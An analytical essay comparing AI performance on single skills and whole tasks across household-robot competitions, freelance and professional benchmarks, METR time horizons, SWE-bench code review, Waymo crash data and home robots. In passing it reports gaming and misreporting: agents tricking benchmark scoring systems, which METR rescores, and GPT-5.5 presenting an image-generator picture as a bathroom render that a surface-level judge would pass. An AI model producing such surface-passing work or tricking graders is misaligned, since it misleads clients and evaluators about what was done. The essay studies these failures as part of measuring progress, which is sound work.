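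A smaller language model also did fairly well with the right tools. *RoboHarness* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had an average Q-score of 0.445 on the first ten tasks from 2025, with five attempts at each. People had written separate prompts for each task. In the runner-up's own tests, its system averaged 0.63 on the same ten tasks, although the time limits differed.

### The cost of that control

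A typical Astra run in the competition took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, because the simulation paused while the model was computing. In a real kitchen, the food would have kept cooking during those pauses. Each run cost tens of dollars in fees. The same team could test its learned policy for about 30 cents per run, or $300 for 1,000 runs.

SenseNova's system was even slower. Preparation and one attempt took an average of more than 400 minutes per task and used over 70 million tokens, including text that the model reread. Later attempts at the same task should take less time because they would not all need to repeat the preparation.

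The rules allowed slow controllers. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) announced a limit of one second of computing per simulation step, excluding the time needed to load the scene. Each simulated second had 30 steps, so a system could take up to 30 times as long as the events it was controlling. The rules also allowed a single decision to take ten minutes.

Trained policies need much more computing in advance but less during each run. Training the runner-up's base model and the specialised versions for its 17 groups took about 13,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The trained system could plan more than four short sequences of movements per second. On 60 tasks that it could complete, its successful runs averaged 211 seconds of simulated time, compared with 313 seconds for the people who recorded the demonstrations.

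### How large the gap can still be

The reports by He and colleagues and by Larchenko and colleagues don't give single-skill success rates, and no such rates appear to be public for the winner, so the gap and retention can't be calculated for the 2026 leaders. The nearest figure comes from short recovery tasks, such as grasping or releasing an object, that Larchenko and colleagues made from their policy's failures. Astra solved every one they tried, but they don't report the number. These tasks weren't the separate steps of the 14 full tasks, so comparing the two results wouldn't measure the gap.

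The full-task results set an upper limit on the gap between single skills and full tasks, because no skill can succeed more than 100% of the time. That limit fell from 87.6 points for the 2025 winner to 51.8 for the 2026 winner. The actual gap may have shrunk by much less, or not at all, if single skills improved as quickly as full tasks.

On some tasks the limit is much lower. The next table compares the runner-up with the version of π0.5 that Ma and colleagues tested on three tasks in Behavior-Skill.

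| Task | π0.5: separate steps | π0.5: full-task Q-score | Runner-up: full-task success | Runner-up: largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make microwave popcorn | 75% | 10% | 97% (29 of 30) | 3 points |
| Cook hot dogs | 69% | 0% | 87% (26 of 30) | 13 points |
| Wash a baseball cap | 80% | 0% | 73% (22 of 30) | 27 points |

The gap for π0.5 was at least 65 points on each of these tasks, so the runner-up's gap must be far smaller. The exact limits are uncertain because the 30 attempts used only ten layouts, three times each.

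Better individual skills could explain the whole improvement on the popcorn task, where π0.5 had done no worse than the product rule predicts. The runner-up finished the task in 97% of attempts, so it must have completed each step in at least 97% of them, counting retries. It was therefore much more reliable at the individual steps than π0.5.

Other tasks remained almost impossible. The runner-up attached the camera to the tripod in 2 of 30 attempts, and never made pizza or cleaned a trumpet. On such tasks the upper limit on the gap is close to 100 points, so it barely narrows the range of possible gaps. A single step that the robot can't do could cause all the failures, as attaching the camera did for π0.5.

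Many of the remaining failures seem to come from inconsistency instead. When He and colleagues took the best result for each public layout from all their earlier tests, the success rate was 79.5%, about twice what the final system achieved in a single try. This figure combines many versions of the system and benefits from luck, and the organisers banned teams from submitting results selected this way. But on about four in five layouts, at least one version had completed the whole task, so an inability to do one of the steps can't explain most of the final system's failures.

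## Tests of whole projects in software and office work

One wrong piece can spoil a paid project, just as it can a household task. In one architecture job, a client sent a scanned property plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The worker had to read the old plan correctly, carry the measurements over to the new one, and build a 3D model that matched it, because even a good picture is no help if it shows a different room from the one in the plan. The worker also had to deliver everything in files the client could use.

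GPT-5.5 failed this job in much the same way. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked good but came from an image generator, and its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A test that scored only the picture would have counted the job as a success.

### Freelance projects

The bathroom job belongs to the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare the AI's files with those of the professional paid for the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good.

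The best system had an automation rate of 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the July figure as 16.1%.)

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

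The rise is too large to be luck. The 95% interval is about 1% to 5% for the launch result and 12% to 21% for Fable 5.

The test set-up changed too. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when a job needed one. It also added a critic, a second agent that opened the files and compared them with the client's brief. The first agent then revised its work. Without a run of an older model in the same set-up, it is unclear how much of the gain came from these additions. They affect the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 less because both had the same kind of help, although Fable 5, which costs more per token, had a spending limit of $150 per project instead of $50.

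On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate is about the same, or slightly higher, on projects that took the professionals longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game as it runs, but finished some digital art and code that would take a person hours. This suggests that particular missing skills matter more than the number of steps, since long projects would fail more often if errors simply piled up. But long and short projects also differ in kind, and with so few successes the pattern could be partly chance.

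Even a perfect score would leave part of the work untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, but in these projects the brief already states much of this.

### Professional tasks with partial credit

A group at the University of California, Berkeley released Agents' Last Exam in June 2026. The test covers 55 fields of professional work. More than 300 experts contributed to it, and graders can verify the outcome of each task. On the hardest tier, frontier models fully passed less than 1% of tasks on average, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026).

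Newer models have since attempted the public tasks. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* gives the share of tasks they passed and an average score.

| Model | Average score | Passed | Estimated cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.2% | 38.2% | $1,340 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 34.2% | $1,100 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.5% | 32.2% | $318 |

These pass rates cover all kinds of public tasks, so comparing them with the figure of less than 1% for the hardest tier would greatly exaggerate the progress.

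All three models had pass rates 24 or 25 points below their average scores. Like the difference between Q-score and full success in the robot competition, this difference comes from requiring a whole task to be right. It doesn't measure the gap between single and integrated tasks, because the models earned their partial credit while attempting the full task, where an early mistake may already have made the later parts harder.

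Confusing pass rates with average scores could make progress look much faster than it was. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists a top average score of 75.8 in November 2026, on a newer version of the test with 122 tasks. That is about twice Opus 5.5's pass rate, but the most comparable earlier figure is Opus 5.5's average score of 63.2%, and even that comes from a different set of tasks.

### How METR estimates time horizons

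METR's time horizon, from which Ord derived the half-life model, expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then has the agent attempt every task six times and fits a logistic curve, on which success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write that curve is

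success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These values imply a logistic curve with a β of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of 8-hour tasks.

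The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length can still succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

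### Recent horizons and their margins of error

The 50% horizon grew quickly after GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated their lengths instead of timing people on them. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

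METR's choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, has much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same article says that the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

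The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages.

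Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then rose almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

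### What time horizons leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They need little knowledge of a particular project, and a program can score the result. In most jobs, people rely on earlier conversations and familiar systems, and work with colleagues. METR therefore compares its time estimates to what a new employee or an outside contractor would need. It also reports that agents did worse on "messier" tasks in its original study.

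METR's long tasks are integrated. METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem and the worker has to remember what they have already tried.

The November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These failures could come from weak judgement rather than trouble combining skills, but they still make a time horizon of a week weaker evidence that a model can do a whole job.

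Records of agents at work inside AI companies also suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

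*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's records with a projection of METR's trend. The projection gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

I wouldn't take the factor of 133 as the size of the gap between clean and messy work. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a different index of model ability rather than measured by METR, and it describes the best models available, which may not be the ones used for the internal work. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is hard to reconcile with a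 horizon of a working week, unless the work inside OpenAI is much harder than METR's tasks of the same length.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A more direct comparison keeps the work the same and adds requirements. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects and uses automated tests to check whether an agent's code change, or patch, solves each problem. The people who maintain such projects also require a patch to leave other features working, follow the project's style, and be readable to other programmers.

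METR first compared the two standards in 2025, with 18 difficult tasks and one model. Scores dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole change, but the reviewers were METR's own staff. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

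The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between maintainers. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

The unadjusted results depend heavily on the choice of measure. The rates below for AI patches combine METR's counts for the five models on 95 problems.

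| Patches | Passed the tests | Maintainers accepted | Gap (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI models | 56% | 21% | 35 | 37% |
| Human reference patches | 100% | 68% | 32 | 68% |

Maintainers accepted about two-thirds of the human patches that passed the tests, but little more than a third of the AI patches that passed. In percentage points, the drop from the test pass rate to the acceptance rate was hardly larger for the models than for the human programmers. The share of passing patches accepted is the better guide because every human patch passed the tests, while nearly half of the AI patches had failed before a maintainer saw them.

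METR warns against treating this as an equal contest between people and AI. The human programmers had usually revised their work in response to comments, while the models had only one attempt. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches. On the other hand, they didn't require the models to write tests for their changes, as a real project would.

These results are the closest in software to a direct measure of the gap, because both scores describe the same patches. They don't show that one skill interfered with another, because METR never asked the models to write clean code as a separate task. The loss could come entirely from weak style or from standards nobody had told the models about. Better instructions might remove much of the loss, and METR says it doesn't claim a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

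The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly through better code quality, which would largely not have shown up in a test score. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

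There is some evidence that acceptance was falling further behind the test score. It rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). But the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, and one of the three projects showed the opposite trend. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results don't cover the models of 2026.

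### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro contains longer and more realistic coding tasks than SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A commenter on tdo's post gave 75% as the best model's score on Verified in August 2025, which is about 50 points above the first Pro score but below the later one.

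This looks like performance on longer tasks catching up with performance on shorter ones within a year, but it is weaker evidence than METR's comparison. The two benchmarks contain different problems from different projects, so part of the original difference was unrelated to combining more work. Both benchmarks' tests also have serious faults.

OpenAI had agents and experienced engineers check the public tasks in Pro. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, which makes correct solutions fail. Others checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks.

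If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 65.9 points of the 80.3% score, so at least 14.4 points must come from broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain 9.4 of those points. The other 5 must come from tasks with some other fault, where the model still produced what the test required. It may have guessed a missing detail from the surrounding code or seen the original solution in training.

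That second possibility is called contamination, and it affects any benchmark built from public code. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, notes that OpenAI had already argued in February 2026 that contamination and poorly designed tests limited what Verified could show about progress. OpenAI then recommended Pro instead, but has since withdrawn that recommendation.

### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

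Contamination and cheating both raise scores without any gain in ability. METR uses programs and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring system, and rescores the ones they find.

An automated judge can also be too generous. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its scores for four older systems matched those given by people, at about 3%. Its scores for newer models were far too high.

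| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But by its scores, the automation rate rose about sixfold from the older systems to Opus 4.8, when it had actually risen two and a half times. To spot a faked picture like GPT-5.5's bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program and inspect the shape, and agents are still poor at using such programs. The judge therefore missed the faults that the agents doing the projects were most likely to produce. Whole-project tests with automated judges may show a closing gap simply because newer models' work looks better on the surface.

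Other faults in these tests lead them to understate what agents can do. An agent that can only type commands can't do much with a video editor, however well it understands the job. A low spending limit can stop a project before it is finished, and most benchmarks don't let the agent ask the client questions or submit a second draft. The changes to the Remote Labor Index set-up were meant to remove some of these handicaps. They give a better estimate of what models can do now, but they make the comparison with 2025 less fair because the older systems didn't have the same help.

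These errors tend to raise scores on coding tests, where the problems and solutions are public and a program marks the work. They are more likely to lower scores on freelance projects, where people judge the files and the work depends on graphical programs. Part of the difference between an 80% pass rate on SWE-bench Pro and 16% on the Remote Labor Index may therefore come from the tests themselves.

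### Are whole projects catching up?

METR's curve gives rough estimates of success rates on software tasks of different lengths. The estimates in the table are for Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and they assume that its curve is as steep as GPT-5's.

| 50% horizon | 15-minute tasks | 8-hour tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | 86% | 26% | 59 |
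| 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 96% | 58% | 38 |

Both rates rise, but the rate for long tasks rises three times as much, mainly because short tasks have little room left to improve. The size of the change is very uncertain, since the difference would be 51 points at one end of the interval for Opus 4.6 and 14 at the other. The short tasks also aren't parts of the long ones, so the difference reflects everything that makes long tasks hard, including steps that would be hard on their own.

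Nobody has tested AI on the separate skills that each Remote Labor Index project needs, so the scores set only an upper limit on the gap, as in the robot competition. That limit fell from 97.5 points at launch to 84.2 in July 2026. METR's code reviews, the only one of these comparisons to judge the same work by both tests and review, showed no sign that the share of work accepted by reviewers was catching up with the share that passed tests, at least up to late 2025.

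In November 2026, Hong tested six newer models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None performed at the level Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

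## Driverless cars and home robots in service

Driverless taxis do a combined task on public roads every day. The car has to detect other road users, predict where they will go, choose a path and follow it in moving traffic. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

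### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows Waymo's own comparison with average human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
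| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row depends on very few events, about 3 Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

At these rates, a Waymo car is in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, or about once in 300,000 five-mile trips. No robot or software agent in the earlier sections was nearly this reliable on an integrated task, although completing a trip without injuries is easier than completing it without any mistakes.

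Waymo's advantage over human drivers is large at intersections, where the car has to predict what several road users will do. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. The difference was smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 for Waymo and an expected 169 for human drivers, partly because careful driving can't stop other drivers from running into the car.

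### How the comparison works

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that US law requires it to file. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's own driving done there.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, which is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same rate. If the human figure counted crashes, the driverless car would look twice as dangerous as the people.

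People also fail to report 32% of injury crashes to police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries, which people are more likely to report.

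Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data don't include the time of day. The human rate also covers cars of all ages, and newer cars usually have better safety features.

### An independent check and its critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, made its own comparison with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on its side. They kept the 22% of crashes that they thought such a person would or might have reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

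Those cars had driven about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so the cars' rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The next table compares the two analyses.

| Area | Waymo's analysis: injury crashes | IIHS: injury crashes | IIHS: all crashes worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |
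| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 77% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | None recorded | 3% more |
| All areas | 82% fewer | 81% fewer | 68% fewer |

The Austin result from IIHS means little because it comes from two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles. The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes overall but less well on single cities. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Both analyses find that Waymo has an advantage in San Francisco, but the size of the advantage in a given city depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark.

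Streetsblog (2026), a news site about streets and transport, suggests that the small advantage in San Francisco may come from inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report. It also considers the human standard much too low. Teoh and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Their human rate reflects how people actually drive, including drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a car is safe.

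Another difficulty is that nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were also driven without a passenger. In the IIHS data, 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car caused a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 with an empty car. By a rough calculation, if the empty-car crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

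The evidence also covers only one company. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. One competitor, Cruise, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo is the most successful developer, so its record may be much better than a typical developer's would be.

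### What makes driverless taxis work

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, after more than a decade of work on a single job. The cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they drive in areas that Waymo has already mapped in detail.

Engineers class these cars as "Level 4", meaning they can do all the driving without supervision, but only in specified places and conditions. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways. Almost half of their 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The cities in Waymo's own comparison get little or no snow. Human drivers usually can't refuse a journey because the road is fast or the weather is bad.

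People also help driverless cars from a distance. In remote assistance, a car requests information or advice from a person when its software is uncertain what to do, but it continues to drive itself. In remote operation, the person controls the car directly. The federal crash database groups the two together, and Teoh and colleagues want them separated. Waymo uses remote assistance, but its crash statistics don't show how often its cars need it.

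Driving also suits robots better than housework does, because a car has to avoid objects, while a robot that loads a dishwasher has to grasp objects of many shapes without breaking them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots across industry, homes and transport. They found that companies already use autonomous navigation commercially, for example to deliver food and move goods around warehouses, but most tasks involving handling or assembling objects were still largely in the laboratory.

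### Failures in unusual conditions

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. The cars were supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm this. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up.

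Each of these requests would have been easy to answer on an ordinary day. But the power cut affected many cars at once, so the failures were not independent, and a support team large enough for normal traffic was too small. Waymo then changed its software to give the cars information about power cuts, so they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation.

A second failure involved a rule that applies only in certain situations. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and children are getting on or off. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped buses. In December Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update. The district had already reported further cases after an earlier software change meant to solve the problem.

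A car that blocks an intersection or passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't change the crash rate. According to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, incidents where cars block intersections or delay emergency vehicles rarely appear in the data that Waymo must report to the federal government. The article describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A low crash rate is therefore good evidence that the cars avoid collisions, but weaker evidence that they handle every situation a competent driver would.

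### Home robots with remote operators

In late July 2026, Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. The robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out rubbish. Homes are a hard place to start. Frandino notes in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that they are cluttered and unpredictable, and that automation has struggled in them before.

People do much of the robots' work remotely. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who wear virtual-reality goggles, see through the robot's cameras and step in when it gets stuck. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS that the robot couldn't walk upstairs and didn't know where to vacuum, so people mostly directed it. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* summarises an earlier interview in which Koch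 said that current AI could not fully control a humanoid robot, and that a person operated it from a central location with AI assisting.

By November, Tau's account of what the robot could do alone had changed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a test by MIT Technology Review, in which cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. For making beds and folding laundry, a person still performed the movements and the robot copied them. The robot may have improved since the summer, or Koch and Weinzierl may have meant different things by "help". For example, both descriptions could fit a robot that pushes a vacuum cleaner by itself after somebody has chosen the room.

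The reporter's own visits didn't go smoothly. On the first, the robot struggled with the stairs at the front of the building, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

Tau also limits what customers can ask for. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* lists ladders, outdoor work, biohazards, medication and cash among the things the robots avoid. An adult must be home for the whole visit.

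None of these reports gives the share of the work the robots do without human control, how long each chore takes or how often people step in. Tau does not appear to have published these figures. By November it had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, so even complete figures would cover few jobs. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS that home robots would need about another decade to do such work effectively.

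Like Tau, 1X depends on remote operators. Its household robot, Neo, did none of the tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). For complicated chores, Neo's owners had to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras.

### The SeeLight trial in China

GigaAI, a Chinese company, unveiled a wheeled household robot called the SeeLight S1 in May 2026. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that the first 100 robots had entered household testing by early June. But they also describe a demonstration in a model apartment in Wuhan and say that trials in real households would open in the third quarter of the year, so it is unclear how many of the 100 robots, if any, were working in occupied homes by early June.

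In the model apartment, one robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in less than eight minutes. Another took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. Both had trained on site for less than a month. GigaAI says that the robot plans its own steps from a spoken request and doesn't follow a script. This may be true, but the robots had practiced in this apartment for weeks, so their performance there can't show how well they would do in another.

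Shen and Du also cite users who found robot housekeeping very slow. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes, and folding one piece of clothing more than ten. They don't say whether these users tried the S1 or another robot. They also don't give the S1's success rate or say how often people had to help.

### Speed and time without help

In Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung proposes better questions to ask about home robots, including whether a robot notices its own mistakes and how long it can work before somebody has to step in. Fung uses laundry as the test and says no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, which includes carrying the basket to the machine, sorting, drying, folding and ironing.

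Robots are further along at folding laundry as a single task. Rivière and Denain found that folding laundry and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use, with reasonable reliability and some success in unfamiliar homes.

They consider speed a smaller problem than reliability. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot can work 20 hours a day, but in that time one that is three times slower would do less than seven hours of human work, and one that is ten times slower would do two. Slowness matters little in a home if the owner is out, but Tau's customers need someone to stay for the visit.

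One demonstration comes close to answering Fung's question about working time for factory and warehouse humanoids. The company Figure filmed a robot sorting packages on a conveyor belt for an hour without cuts. Rivière and Denain report a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. The robot occasionally struggled but recovered without long failures. An hour of continuous work is much more informative than a short edited clip, but the robot stayed at one workstation and handled only a few types of packages.

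### What the HomeBody demonstration establishes

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) showed a humanoid robot tidying a kitchen it had never seen before. Its instructions were to gather the coffee bags in one place and throw away the spoiled milk and orange juice. In another task, a person asked for medicine that was out of sight in a drawer. The robot found the right drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton.

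The robot first explored the kitchen, collecting video, laser scans and records of its own position. OpenAI's Astra model used these to build a virtual copy of the room, which helped the system keep track of objects after they left the robot's view. When a request came, Astra chose from a small set of existing skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. Separate controllers carried out the movements. After each skill, Astra received the result and could try again or change the plan.

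Most robots of this kind use a vision-language-action model between the planner and the movements. HomeBody doesn't use one, and it needed no training data from that kitchen. Seven months earlier, Rivière and Denain had found that developers rarely showed robots working in new settings without retraining. The HomeBody demonstration shows that a general model and a few reusable skills can be enough for a long task in an unfamiliar room.

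A video of a robot completing a task once can't show how often the robot would succeed. Suppose a robot completes a task in only 10% of attempts. If its developers try 20 times, they have an 88% chance of filming at least one success. Viewers would need to know the number of failed attempts to tell this robot from one that nearly always works. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 90% of the time, developers would need 29 successes in a row. To show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, they would need 299.

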